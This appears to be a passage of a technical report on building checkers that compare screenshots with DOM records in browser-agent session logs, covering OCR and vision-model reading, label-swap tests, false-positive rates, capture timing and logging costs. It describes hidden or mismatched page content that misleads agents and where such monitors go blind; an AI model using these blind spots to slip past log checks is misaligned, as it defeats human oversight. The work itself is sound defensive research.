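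The models' scores of 91% to 93% are also no better than the 93.3% exact-match rate of the OCR model in the LiveWorkspace tests, which had no options to choose from. The two tests used different material, but their results are no reason to prefer a vision-language model to OCR software for plain text. It makes more sense to use the vision-language model to reread text where OCR has already found a mismatch.

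Cropping seems to matter as well as hiding the DOM. *Found but Not Read* (Xia, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that adding OCR text to images of document pages raised models' accuracy on questions about the pages by 13 to 16 percentage points. Cropping the image to the relevant passage gave most of the same benefit, but drawing a box around the passage on the full page gave none. A checker should therefore crop to the order total rather than highlight it. Added text didn't help with charts and figures and sometimes made the answers worse, so the checker should also give the model only the image for the price chart.

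Cropping the image can't stop the model from correcting what it reads. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) warns that the language knowledge that helps these models read can also make them silently rewrite imperfect text. In *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues changed characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic texts and compared five open models with two traditional OCR systems. In both languages, every model's output differed more from the displayed text than either OCR system's did.

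English prices and buttons differ greatly from Ancient Greek, but the same tendency to correct text could affect a misspelled company name or a product code that resembles a word. If the screen shows "Amazom" and the DOM contains "Amazon", a model that corrects the spelling will hide the difference. OCR software is better for the first reading of such fields. A price offers less to correct, and a tight crop around the total also removes the item price and delivery charge, which a model might otherwise use to calculate an expected total.

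The method also depends on the structure to position each crop. If the box is wrong, the model may read the neighbouring field correctly and cause a false positive. The method misses text that appears only in the pixels unless the structure provides a box to crop, as it does for the canvas.

### Prompts, certificates and the consistency gate

A checker's developer might prefer to keep both records in the prompt and tell the model to trust the screenshot. This worked well for GPT-5.4, whose PFG on web text fell from 0.51 to 0.05 when Zhang and colleagues told it that the screenshot was authoritative. Placing the screenshot before the DOM in the prompt also helped, cutting the rate at which the model followed the DOM from 0.55 to 0.24.

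The same kind of instruction hardly helped when models had to act. Zhang and colleagues gave four open models a screenshot and a list of its elements, and asked them to click the element with a certain label. They swapped the label with another element's in the list but not on the screen. They then compared an unprotected agent with three safeguards:

- A prompt told the model to give priority to the screenshot.
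- A certificate check cropped the element the model had chosen and asked whether the crop showed the requested label. If not, it refused the click. Zhang, Zheng and Yang's evidence-checking system inspired this design.
- A consistency gate made the same check, but after a failure it searched the other elements on the screen for one whose crop showed the label.

These are the ranges across the four models on MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks in a real browser:

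| Safeguard | Task error | Clicked the element named in the altered list | Refused to click | Extra model calls per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96–1.00 | 0.93–0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt | 0.95–1.00 | 0.92–0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Certificate | 0.96–1.00 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.59–0.77 | 1 |
| Consistency gate | 0.56–0.75 | 0.28–0.43 | 0 | 1.8–2.0 |

The prompt may have failed because the models had to answer with a number from the list, which tied the answer to the altered text. In a test on Android screens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the structure 11% of the time when it answered with screen coordinates and 98% of the time when it answered with a text label. A log checker only has to read, so GPT-5.4's improvement may be more relevant to it than the failure on clicks. But those two results came from different models and tasks, so developers would have to test the prompt on their own model, unless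 they leave the DOM's value out of the model's input.

The certificate results are the most useful for a consistency check because each refusal is in effect a flag. About a fifth to two-fifths as many clicks on the wrong element got through as with the unprotected agent. In a log, these would be misses. However, the check asked the model whether the crop showed a particular label, which may have encouraged it to agree. Asking the model to copy the text would remove that hint, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this version on the same clicks.

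The crop check did much better on elements that existed only in the structure. Without protection, models clicked these in 69% to 95% of cases. The certificate reduced this to zero, and the gate reduced it to between 3% and 7%. Models seem to reject a crop more reliably when the element is missing from it than when the element's words are wrong.

False positives occur when the checker reports a mismatch between records that agree. On MiniWoB++, the certificate raised the error rate from at most 0.01 to between 0.06 and 0.10 because it refused some correct clicks. On AndroidWorld, which uses ordinary phone apps with denser screens, the error rate was as high as 0.48. A checker that flagged every failed crop could therefore produce many false positives on a crowded page.

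When the records agreed, the gate's error rate on MiniWoB++ stayed within 0.04 of the unprotected agent's. Its second search could recover the right element after a mistaken rejection. A log checker can do the same by reading a wider crop and the neighbouring elements before it raises a flag. The extra reading takes more computation on dense screens, where the gate needed 3.3 to 5.5 model calls per action. The gate also helped less on those screens, where task error was still between 0.68 and 0.94 with the labels swapped.

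## False positives and how to count them

The crop check described earlier wrongly rejected up to 10% of correct elements in simple web tasks. A session log contains thousands of elements and very few material disagreements, so at that rate nearly all of a checker's flags could be wrong.

### Three outcomes behind a flag

When a check raises a flag, one of these things has happened:

- The check misread a record. For example, OCR turned "Friday" into "Fnday", and the records actually agree.
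- The records differ harmlessly. The DOM contains the text of a closed menu, and the screenshot shows only the menu's button.
- The records differ materially, as with the two order totals.

OCR misreadings and menu text that is missing from the screenshot both produce false positives, but they need different remedies. A better OCR engine will prevent some misreadings, but it can't recover text that isn't in the image. Developers can make a check look more accurate than it is by counting every real difference as a correct flag, even changes as small as the two-pixel ones that Viser detected.

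Misreadings often share a single technical cause. *AI Agents for Web Testing* (2025) describes an agent that looked for bugs on 120 websites. Of the bugs it reported, 85% were false positives, mostly because of limitations in the software that controlled the browser. Its security settings, for example, could block a PDF, and the agent would report the failure as a bug in the website. A few errors came from missing context, as when the agent flagged a reference to a 2029 conference as a typo.

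Han found a similar fault in WebFovea, which compares a summary of the DOM before and after each action. The summary originally covered only the main page, so when a click inside an iframe worked, WebFovea reported "no detectable change" and the model abandoned the action. A consistency checker that omitted iframes would produce a false positive for every word in a payment form inside an iframe, and the single correction of including iframes would remove them all.

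Harmless differences are harder to remove because they come from ordinary document features. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) examined 4,263 ordinary office documents for features that can show a reader one thing and give a language model another, such as hidden columns and alternative text for images. Of those documents, 748 (17.5%) had at least one such feature. All these features have legitimate uses, so their presence alone doesn't indicate a problem.

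Sorting errors by cause shows developers what to fix. *RMSWeb* (2026) does this for an automatic judge that decides, mainly from screenshots, whether a web agent has completed its task. In about 42% of the successful runs that the judge had marked as failures, the necessary evidence was only in the DOM. In another 37%, the screenshots contained enough evidence but the judge overlooked some of it. The remaining 21% were reasoning errors. Reading the screenshots more carefully could correct the second group, but correcting the first requires access to the DOM.

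### Elements, steps, pages and sessions

The same number of false flags can give very different error rates, depending on what the checker's developers count. Suppose a session has 40 steps on eight pages, with 200 text elements at each step, and the checker raises 40 false flags. The flags could come from OCR misreading the slogan in the site's header at every step, or from one slow-loading page where 40 elements appear in the DOM before they appear on the screen.

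| Unit | Slogan misread at every step | One slow page |
|---|---|---|
| Element comparisons with a false flag | 40 of 8,000 (0.5%) | 40 of 8,000 (0.5%) |
| Steps with a false flag | 40 of 40 (100%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| Pages with a false flag | 8 of 8 (100%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| Sessions with a false flag | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

Each case has only one underlying cause, so a reviewer could dismiss it quickly if the checker grouped the flags. Otherwise, the reviewer would have to read 40 separate reports.

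Published figures for real differences also depend on the unit counted. *Towards Automated Accessibility Report Generation for Mobile Apps* (Swearngin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research on elements that were visible on the screen but had no match in the app's structure. At least one such element appeared on 59% of screens, and 94% of apps had at least one affected screen. Neither figure is the share of elements without a match.

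Counting by step can also hide mistakes. In *WebTestPilot*, Teoh et al. (2026) insert a bug into a web application and count a failed test as correct if it fails at the step with the bug, and as a false positive if it fails at any other step. Under that definition, a test that failed at the right step for an unrelated reason would apparently count as correct. A consistency check should therefore report the element and the two conflicting values, so that a person can confirm it found the right problem.

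A checker can avoid repeated flags by reusing its result when the page hasn't changed since the last step, but it needs a reliable test for change. WebFovea's summary originally recorded only the length of the page text. Han found that it missed a tooltip replaced by another of equal length, and it would also miss an order total that changed from "$49.00" to "$59.00". Han added a hash, a short code computed from the text itself, for some kinds of action.

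### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on three quantities: the share of comparisons with a material disagreement (p), the share of those disagreements that the check detects (d), and the share of the other comparisons that it wrongly flags (f):

precision = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The 40-step session has 40 × 200 = 8,000 comparisons. If four of them involve a material disagreement and the check detects 90% of those, it raises 3.6 correct flags on average. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also raises 7,996 × 0.01, or about 80, false flags. The table compares this case with a lower error rate and with a check limited to 60 elements that the agent clicked or quoted.

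| Comparisons | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1% | 3.6 | 80 | 96% |
| 8,000 | 0.1% | 3.6 | 8 | 69% |
| 60 | 1% | 3.6 | 0.6 | 13% |

These inputs are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. With them, about 80 of 84 flags are wrong at a 1% false-positive rate, and about 8 of 12 are wrong at 0.1%. To make half the flags correct without narrowing the check, the developers would have to reduce the rate to about 0.045%.

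Limiting the check to 60 elements cuts the false flags to fewer than one per session. However, the last row assumes all four disagreements are among those elements. If only one is, the check raises 0.9 correct flags and 0.6 false ones on average, and it can't find the other three. An agent that never clicked or quoted the renewal sentence may still have agreed to a subscription, so the list should also include prices and conditions near anything the agent clicked.

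Even a false-positive rate of 1% is an ambitious target. In the LiveWorkspace tests, OCR output failed to match the page text exactly for 6.7% of items. At that rate, 8,000 comparisons would produce 536 mismatches before normalisation and rereading. Zhang and colleagues' crop check had an error rate of 6% to 10% on simple web tasks, which would produce roughly four to six false flags on 60 elements. Its worst measured rate on Android apps, 48%, would produce about 29.

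*Flow-A11y* (2026) tests an automatic accessibility checker against 765 reference verdicts, 31 of which were failures. The checker reported 29 failures, and 12 were correct. The 17 false reports are 2.3% of the 734 cases without a failure, but 59% of the failures it reported.

Developers also need to publish the share of undecided results, because a tool can avoid false flags by leaving most cases undecided. In the same test, a general-purpose browser agent raised only three false flags in the 734 cases (0.4%), a much lower rate than the specialised checker's. But it found none of the 31 failures and left 94.5% of all cases undecided, compared with 39.7% for the specialised checker. Axe-core's claim of zero false positives would be easier to assess alongside the share of results it returns as "incomplete".

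### The nearest evidence on precision

No one appears to have published a false-positive rate for a complete checker that compares screenshots with the DOM across browser-agent sessions. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who audited the differences they collected from websites and Android apps.

| Type of candidate | Collected | Kept after the audit | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
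| aria-label differs from visible text | 55 | 48 | 87% |
| title attribute differs from visible text | 105 | 92 | 88% |
| Stale snapshot | 65 | 42 | 65% |
| Android node marked as invalid or background | 250 | 114 | 46% |

It is tempting to subtract these shares from 100% and call the results false-positive rates, but that would be wrong for several reasons.

For the web candidates, two annotators tried to identify the on-screen value from the screenshot alone. Zhang and colleagues discarded a candidate if either annotator couldn't confirm the value, which often happened with stale prices because they were small. The records may still have differed in those cases. When the annotators gave a definite answer, it matched the proposed value 96% to 97% of the time, so most of the 43 discarded web candidates were probably unreadable rather than wrong. The annotators were apparently models, which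 may struggle with different text than people do.

The audit also didn't test whether a difference was material. The annotators never saw the structured record, so they couldn't judge whether a tooltip would mislead anyone. An aria-label that described a button in different words could pass the audit and still be a false positive in a consistency check.

The Android candidates came from human labels in the CLAY dataset, not from an automatic check. Two auditors agreed on 228 of the 250 candidates (91.2%). Both reported the element absent in 114 cases, so both must have seen it in about 114 others and disagreed on about 22. These results don't measure how often an automatic test would be wrong, because CLAY's labels also cover background objects that are still visible.

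Calculating a false-positive rate requires the number of comparisons without a material disagreement, which is unknown for this crawl. Even a perfect audit of the candidates could therefore estimate only precision.

*PhantomLint* reports a false-positive rate of about 0.092% for its search for hidden instructions in documents. This is close to the 0.1% in the worked example, but it is counted per document, so it means about one false alarm in 1,100 documents. The tool also runs OCR only on passages that resemble instructions to a language model, which most academic papers don't contain. A checker that compared every price and date on a web page would have far more chances to make a mistake.

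### Requiring two checks to agree

Developers can reduce false positives by raising a flag only when two checks both report a disagreement. Suppose each check has a false-positive rate of 1% and detects 90% of material disagreements. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same element in 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of cases, and both will detect 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the material disagreements. In 8,000 comparisons with four material disagreements, that gives an average of 0.8 false flags and 3.2 correct ones, so about one flag in five would be wrong.

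The two checks' errors are unlikely to be independent. The rate of shared errors is f₁ × s, where f₁ is the first check's false-positive rate and s is the share of its errors that the second check repeats. If s is 50%, the two checks together will raise about 40 false flags and no more than 3.6 correct ones. The second check then halves the false flags, whereas it would cut them by 99% if the errors were independent.

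Two checks tend to repeat each other's errors when they use the same data. If the screenshot is too small, two OCR engines may both misread the fine print. If an element's bounding box is in the wrong place, OCR and a vision-language model may both correctly read the field beside it. A long gap between saving the DOM and taking the screenshot affects every check that compares them. To estimate s, developers can take the first check's known false flags and count how many the second also raises. The second check's overall error rate doesn't measure this overlap.

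It therefore helps to combine checks that can fail for different reasons. For the delivery date, a paint-order calculation can detect an opaque banner on top, and OCR can confirm that the screenshot shows the banner's words instead of the date. But both checks must be able to detect the difference. No visibility test can detect the conflict between the order totals, so requiring confirmation from one would suppress a correct flag.

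The alternative is to raise a flag when either check finds a problem. This catches more disagreements but also raises more false flags. Two independent checks, each with a 1% false positive rate, would wrongly flag almost 2% of comparisons, or about 160 in the example session.

Running two checks in sequence gives the same final flags as requiring them to agree, but the second check only has to run on elements the first one flagged. Running the faster check first can save a lot of time. PhantomLint works this way, searching for suspicious phrases before it runs OCR. But the second check can't recover anything the first one misses.

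Filters that exclude part of the page can also miss real faults. Grewal and colleagues acknowledge that their browser-comparison tool misses faults in the advertisements and changing content it ignores.

### Hiding issues with no match in the pixels

Swearngin and colleagues use pixels to filter the results of an accessibility scanner for iPhone apps. The scanner lists possible faults, such as a missing label, with a bounding box for each. A separate model detects buttons, text and other elements in the screenshot. If it finds no element that matches a reported fault, the system treats the fault as a false positive and hides it.

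Swearngin and colleagues don't report how many faults the filter hid or how many of those were real. People in their user study gave the finished reports a median score of 4 out of 5 for cleanliness, but this score doesn't isolate the filter's effect because the reports also grouped similar screens and removed duplicates. The reports for the three apps in the study still contained 444 to 596 warnings each, about 9 to 11 per screen, and six participants said the amount of information could be overwhelming.

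A consistency checker can't use this filter, because structure-only text has no matching element in the pixels. The filter would remove the correct flags for the fine print and the delivery date. The checker would do better to treat a detector's failure to find an element as evidence that the element is hidden, along with the visibility tests.

Another feature is more useful. When a person marks a fault as one to ignore, the system looks for the same element in later reports and hides the fault there too. A reviewer of session logs could use this to dismiss a harmless difference once instead of at every step. Swearngin and colleagues tested the matching on about 138,000 labelled elements in pairs of similar screens:

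| Matching method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Image matching only | 87.5% | 96.3% |
| With exact text matching | 89.4% | 95.4% |
| With approximate text matching | 88.9% | 96.8% |
| All rules, including the type and grouping of elements | 97.7% | 98.7% |

With all the rules, precision was 99.2% on nearly identical screens but 91.7% when the page had scrolled, and browser agents scroll often. These figures may be slightly too high, since Swearngin and colleagues apparently chose the matching thresholds on the same dataset.

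Approximate matching can also be dangerous for prices. The system ignores punctuation and treats text as matching if it is at least 90% similar. "Order total: $49.00" and "Order total: $59.00" differ in one of the 16 remaining characters, so they are about 94% similar and would match. If a reviewer had dismissed an earlier flag on the total, the system could then hide an important new one. A checker should save both values with each dismissal and flag the mismatch again if either changes.

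### Building a labelled sample

To measure their own error rates, a checker's developers need examples that people have labelled:

1. Collect sessions from many websites. Put some websites in a set for choosing thresholds and keep the others for the final test. Swearngin and colleagues divided their screen-grouping data by app for the same reason, so that screens from one app never appeared in both training and testing.
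2. Run the checks with loose thresholds, so that the sample includes flags that stricter settings would remove.
3. For each flag, show one person only the screenshot and another only the structured record. Ask both the same questions, such as how much the order costs.
4. Have a third person compare the answers with the check's output and label the flag as a misreading, a harmless difference, a material difference or undecidable.
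5. Have other people label part of the sample again, and report how often the labels agree.

Keeping the undecidable cases in the sample avoids a problem in the audits by Zhang and colleagues, which remove unreadable text and wrong candidates together.

Labelling flags gives an estimate of precision but doesn't reveal misses. In the example session, the check misses an average of 0.4 disagreements, or about one in every 20,000 unflagged comparisons, so people would have to read tens of thousands of comparisons to find a few misses. It is more practical to plant disagreements in copies of the logs, for instance by changing a digit in the saved DOM, and count how many the check finds.

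Planted disagreements can be too easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues found that the false values they inserted had a median normalised edit distance of 0.89 from the true ones, compared with 0.80 for natural differences. Developers should include small changes to prices and dates, because these are plausible and important.

Measuring a checker's error rates requires a set of known disagreements, and comparing a new tool with an old one can't replace that. *Scenario Driven and Context Aware Automated Accessibility Testing for Android Apps* describes a tool that reported 3,991 issues, compared with 2,321 from an older tool. The abstract claims a 41.84% reduction in the false-negative rate, which equals the difference between the two totals divided by 3,991. This calculation seems to treat every additional report as a real issue, although a user study found an accuracy of 90.56%. The abstract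 also claims a 21% reduction in false positives but doesn't specify whether that means 21 percentage points or 21% of the earlier rate.

The sample has to be large enough to support the false-positive rate that the check's developers want to claim. If a check raises no false flags in n independent comparisons, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 comparisons without a false flag. Elements on the same page often share a cause of error, so 3,000 elements from 15 pages would be much weaker evidence than 3,000 from hundreds of websites.

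*A11yLTLNav* (2026) is a good model for reporting precision. Its tool reported 309 accessibility failures, of which 274 were correct, giving a precision of 88.7% with a 95% confidence interval of 82.2% to 93.8%. Treating every report as independent would give a narrower interval, about 85% to 92%, so the published one probably allows for related failures. The paper also gives the precision of separate runs, which ranged from 85.9% to 88.7%.

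### Setting thresholds

Developers can use the first set of websites to plot the detection rate against false flags per session at different thresholds. They can then choose the threshold at which the check detects the most disagreements without raising more false flags than their reviewers can handle. Different kinds of content need separate thresholds. Swearngin and colleagues, for example, require 90% similarity for text, 80% for icons and 50% for pictures.

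The acceptable number of false flags depends on how much harm a miss would do. At one minute per flag, a reviewer would spend 84 minutes on the 84 flags in the first example and find 3.6 material disagreements, or one every 23 minutes. That could be worthwhile for payments or medical bookings, but not for casual browsing. These figures hold only if reviewers read the last flag as carefully as the first, which is doubtful when nearly all the flags are wrong. *PhantomLint* warns that frequent false alarms cause "alert fatigue" and lead people to discard a tool.

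If the labelled sample contains a larger share of real disagreements than ordinary logs do, as Browserbite's half-and-half sample did, the precision measured on it will be too high. Developers should take the detection and false-positive rates from the sample and put them into the formula for precision with a realistic value of p.

Thresholds also have to reflect what people can see. PhantomLint's OCR engine could read #FEFEFE text on a white background, which is practically invisible to a person. The OCR text would then match the DOM, and a consistency check would miss the hidden sentence. PhantomLint avoids this by blurring low-contrast areas before it runs OCR. The right amount of blur depends on the OCR engine and the screenshot's scale, so developers should retest it on the labelled sample whenever either changes.

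## Running the checks over agent session logs

A developer who wants to run these checks on every session relies on four premises:

1. The two records of a step describe the same moment.
2. The log contains the data that the checks need.
3. The computation is affordable.
4. Somebody, or some program, can act on the flags.

Most of the work to meet the first two conditions has to happen in the logger, before the session starts. Running the checks takes little compute if the developer saves the most compute-heavy ones for a few elements. Acting on the flags is harder, because it takes people's time and depends on what each flag contains.

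### The capture gap

Saving a structured record takes time. Liu and colleagues, who built the desktop-agent tool TACTILE, recorded an agent scheduling a Zoom meeting on a Mac. Reading the accessibility tree took between 0.24 and 0.85 seconds for each of the task's eleven snapshots, and one of the trees had 468 elements. Any delay before the screenshot adds to these times. A browser may be faster or slower than a desktop application, so developers should time their own logger.

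A slow capture can also mix two states of the page. Suppose a logger reads the order page's shipping line ("Free"), a script then adds $10 for shipping, and the logger reads the new total of $59.00. The record now combines free shipping with a total that includes the $10 charge, a combination the page never displayed. A snapshot command that runs as one uninterrupted task on the browser's main thread avoids this, because the page's scripts can't run during the snapshot.

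If a field changes every T seconds and the capture starts at a random moment, the chance that the field changes during a shorter gap of g seconds is g / T. The table uses TACTILE's fastest and slowest reading times as example values of g.

| Field | Changes every | Chance of a change in 0.24 s | Chance of a change in 0.85 s | Expected stale values in 40 steps at 0.85 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1 second | 24% | 85% | 34 |
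| Share price | 10 seconds | 2.4% | 8.5% | 3.4 |
| Delivery estimate | 60 seconds | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.6 |

The formula underestimates the risk for fields that change in response to the agent's actions. An order total may change only once in a session, but that change comes just after the agent chooses a shipping method, when many loggers capture the page.

The simplest remedy is to save the start and end time of each capture, using the same clock. If the DOM capture runs from a₁ to a₂ and the screenshot follows from b₁ to b₂, the two readings of any field are between b₁ − a₂ and b₂ − a₁ apart. For a DOM capture from 0 to 0.30 seconds and a screenshot from 0.35 to 0.50, the gap is between 0.05 and 0.50 seconds. Timestamps don't prevent stale snapshots, but they help explain them. A gap of half a second can explain a countdown that reads 4:59 in the DOM and 4:58 in the screenshot, but not one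 that reads 4:59 and 4:30.

**DOM captures before and after the screenshot.** The logger can also save the DOM twice, with the screenshot in between. The order total could then give these results:

| DOM before | Screenshot | DOM after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$49.00" | "$59.00" | "$49.00" | Conflicting values |
| "$49.00" | "$59.00" | "$59.00" | The earlier DOM is stale, and the later one matches |
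| "$49.00" | "$49.00" | "$59.00" | The total changed after the screenshot, and the earlier DOM matches |
| "$49.00" | "$54.00" | "$59.00" | Undecided, because the total was changing |

Taking one screenshot between two DOM captures, rather than one DOM capture between two screenshots, lets a program compare the two DOM values exactly, without OCR errors. With either method, a change that the browser hasn't drawn yet can look like a conflict, so the logger should wait for a new frame before taking a screenshot.

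A logger can use MutationObserver, a browser interface that notifies a script when the DOM changes, to check whether the page was stable during capture. If the logger counts no changes between the start of the DOM capture and the end of the screenshot, it doesn't need to save the DOM again. The page may still have changed visibly, because MutationObserver doesn't report text typed into a form field, drawing on a canvas, video frames or style animations. To detect those, the logger needs repeated screenshots of the region.

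Pausing the page's scripts during both captures would close most of the gap, as it did in the canvas-game test. In a real session, though, a pause could interrupt a countdown or a payment, and the logger would then have altered the session it was recording.

### What a Chromium snapshot can save

Chromium's captureSnapshot command is the most useful single source for later checks, but by default it leaves out several things they need. Chromium's definition of the command divides the data as follows:

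| Data | How to get it | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Position and character range of each run of text | Included | Match page text with OCR output |
| Typed values, ticked boxes and selected options | Included | Check the state of a form |
| Scroll position and page size | Included | Work out what was in the window |
| Computed styles | List each property by name | Test visibility and text colour |
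| Paint order | Request it | Find out which element is on top |
| Offset, client and scroll rectangles | Request them | Find content that doesn't fit its container |
| Blended background colours | Request them (experimental) | Calculate contrast |
| Opacity of the text colour | Request it (experimental) | Find faint text |

With the last two, a checker can test contrast long after the page has closed. For the order page's fine print, the snapshot should give a text opacity of 0.05 and a white background. If the logger also requested the `color` property, the checker can calculate the ratio of 1.12:1 directly. According to Chromium, the opacity value is based on all the overlapping elements, so developers should test it on text that overlaps an unrelated half-transparent panel before relying on it.

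The client and scroll rectangles help detect truncated text. If the text needs 420 pixels and its box has room for 260, part of it is probably hidden. A checker can then search the hidden part for conditions such as the $15 returns fee.

Positions in the snapshot are measured from the top of the document, so to match them to the screenshot, the checker subtracts the scroll position and multiplies by the device pixel ratio. If the order total is 1,100 pixels down the document and the page has scrolled by 800 pixels, the total is 300 pixels down the window and, at a ratio of 2, 600 pixels down the image. The snapshot has no field for the window's size or the device pixel ratio, so the logger must save both separately.

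Each text box covers a run of characters rather than a single word. The 25 characters of "Arrives Friday 16 October" fill a box 240 pixels wide, an average of 9.6 pixels per character. "October" starts after 18 characters, so it should begin about 173 pixels from the left edge. The true position will differ a little because letters vary in width. If a few pixels matter, the logger has to measure each word during the session.

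The whole interface is experimental in Chromium, and the exact division into text boxes may change between versions, so a log should include the browser's version number. Selenium's library also offers the options for styles, rectangles, paint order and blended backgrounds, so developers don't have to work with the browser's protocol directly.

### Which logs allow which checks

Many sessions exist only as logs in other formats. Playwright can save a trace, which contains DOM snapshots taken around each action and a strip of screenshots. rrweb, an open-source recorder, saves the DOM once and then every later change, so a player can rebuild the page as it was at any moment in the session. The table shows what a checker can do with each type of log.

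| Log | Visibility and contrast | Occlusion | OCR against page text | Re-rendering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and accessibility tree | Little, because the tree has no opacity or colours | No | Yes, best with saved positions | No |
| Screenshot and full snapshot with layout data | Yes, if the logger requested the styles | Yes, with paint order and backgrounds | Yes | Only with saved stylesheets, fonts and images |
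| Playwright trace | On the re-rendered page | On the re-rendered page | Yes, if the screenshots are sharp enough | Yes, within the limits below |
| rrweb recording | On the rebuilt page | On the rebuilt page | Only if the logger also took screenshots | Yes, but there is no original image to compare |
| Video only | No | No | No page text to compare | No |

A screenshot and an accessibility tree are enough to find the order page's conflicting total and mismatched button. With only those, a checker would report the fine print as page text that OCR couldn't find, but not the reason. With a full snapshot, it can also report that the fine print was at 5% opacity, or that a banner covered the delivery date. An rrweb recording has structured page data without pixels, and a video has only pixels, so neither supports a consistency check alone. A developer could pair them if both had timestamps from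 the same clock.

### The agent's copy of the page

Some loggers save only what the agent's model received, which can differ greatly from the page. *Beyond Pixels* (Schiepanski and Piël, 2025) describes agents, such as Browser Use, that receive a screenshot with labels drawn on it and a text list of the labelled elements. OCR would read those labels as page text, and a visual diff would report each one as a difference. The logger should therefore also save a screenshot without the labels.

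The other kind is downsampling, which makes the DOM small enough for a model to read. Schiepanski and Piël's algorithm, D2Snap, does this in three ways:

- It replaces some nested elements with their own contents.
- It removes attributes with a low relevance score.
- It ranks the sentences in each piece of text and removes the least central ones.

Schiepanski and Piël's main configuration keeps only two sentences of a five-sentence passage. If the renewal sentence is one of the three removed, OCR will find it on the screen and the checker will wrongly report pixel-only text. The opposite error can occur when the algorithm replaces a hidden element with its contents, because this removes the attribute that hid the text but keeps the text. Schiepanski and Piël acknowledge that attributes can lose their meaning this way and suggest removing hidden parts of the page beforehand.

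This is acceptable in a tool for choosing where to click. With that configuration, a GPT-4o agent chose the right target on 73% of 52 page snapshots, compared with 67% with labelled screenshots, a difference that could be due to chance. But a checker needs the full DOM. TACTILE's logger is a good model because it gives the agent a short list of elements and writes the complete state to a separate file. With both, a reviewer can tell whether the agent overlooked a price or never received it.

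### Tests that need a page

Hit testing and the text-removal test can't run on saved data, because hit testing depends on the browser's current layout and the text-removal test needs the browser to draw the page again. Paint order can usually replace hit testing, but logs contain no substitute for redrawing the page.

A checker can re-render the page and run these tests on the copy, but the copy may differ from the original in several ways:

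- **Canvas.** The price chart is blank, like any other canvas that a script drew.
- **Frames.** A payment form from another website is missing unless the logger connected to its frame separately.
- **Fonts.** If the original font is unavailable, the browser uses another with letters of a different width. One line that wraps early can push everything below it down.
- **Expired resources.** Websites delete old stylesheets when they release new ones, and some image addresses stop working after a few hours. A later request may also return a new version of the file or a login page.

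Saving every stylesheet, font and image during the session prevents most of the last two problems. It doesn't help with the canvas or with frames that the logger never captured.

Before trusting a copy, a checker should compare the positions of its text boxes with those in the original snapshot. When Xiao and colleagues compare two versions of a page, they ignore differences of up to 12 pixels in an element's centre, and of up to 2 pixels or 5%, whichever is larger, in its width or height. Similar limits would be a reasonable start. If the order total has moved by 40 pixels in the copy, the checker should treat any occlusion result for it as undecided.

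### Storage and computing costs

A log that stores the raw HTML and a full-page screenshot at every step would take up about 116 GB for 1,000 sessions of 40 steps, and screenshots would account for 81% of it. This estimate uses average sizes from Schiepanski and Piël's 52 snapshots, taken from 18 web tasks, which were 559 KB for the HTML and 2.35 MB for the screenshot. A second DOM capture at every step would add 22 GB, while a second screenshot would add 94 GB. Individual pages vary widely, layout data would make the structured record larger, and screenshots of only the window would be smaller.

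The text list that accompanies a labelled screenshot averaged under 6 KB. Schiepanski and Piël's agent was right 62% of the time with the list alone and 67% of the time when it also had the image, a difference that could be due to chance. Saving only the list would cut storage by more than 99%, but no check could then find a conflict because there would be no pixels to compare with the text.

The table estimates processing times from the published averages for single pages, images or elements.

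| Work | Average time | Time for 40,000, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| XCompat's layout comparison, once the renderings are ready | 0.127 s | 1.4 hours |
| Tesseract OCR on a CPU | 0.453 s | 5 hours |
| Verve's test of one overlap in a live page | 4.08 s | 45 hours |
| LiveWorkspace's local image analysis | 10.2 s | 113 hours |
| One GPT-5.2 call to describe a page's structure | 11.6 s | 129 hours |

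The 10.2-second figure comes from Xiao and colleagues and appears to cover OCR with PP-OCRv6, layout detection and colour extraction, all on a CPU. OCR alone should take less time. A pixel-by-pixel diff needs only a few calculations for each of about a million pixels, so loading the saved page will usually take longer than comparing the images.

These times aren't a serious obstacle, because a developer can process many steps at once. At an assumed price of five cents per processor-hour, the image analysis would cost about $6. Even if it kept 16 processors busy throughout, it would cost about $90.

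The cost of a model depends mostly on how much of the page it receives. This table uses Schiepanski and Piël's average token counts for GPT-4o and an assumed price of $2 per million input tokens. (Tokens are the pieces of text or image that a model processes.)

| Input for each step | Tokens per step | Tokens for 40,000 steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 2,290 | 92 million | $183 |
| Screenshot and downsampled DOM | 23,420 | 937 million | $1,874 |
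| Screenshot and raw DOM | 142,070 | 5.7 billion | $11,366 |

The raw DOM makes the input about 62 times as large, and 42% of the raw snapshots were too long for GPT-4o to accept. Xiao and colleagues' structure call also produced about 450 output tokens per page, which would add $180 to the input cost for 40,000 steps at an assumed $10 per million output tokens. Model prices change often, so the ratios are more reliable than the dollar amounts.

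Giving a model the whole DOM is therefore both the most expensive option and the one that encourages the model to copy the DOM's value instead of reading the screen.

### A schedule for the checks

A sensible schedule runs the cheapest tests on everything and the expensive ones on a few elements:

1. On every step, use the snapshot to test styles, opacity, position, paint order and accessible names.
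2. Run OCR on the elements that the agent clicked, filled in or quoted, and on prices, dates and conditions near them.
3. Give a vision-language model a crop of each element that is still undecided.
4. Send the remaining conflicts and unresolved cases to a reviewer.

OCR should run on every chosen element, regardless of the structural test results. The order total passes every structural test, so running OCR only on elements flagged by those tests would miss the wrong price. A small random sample of the other elements is also worth checking, since it may reveal a kind of disagreement that the selection rule doesn't cover.

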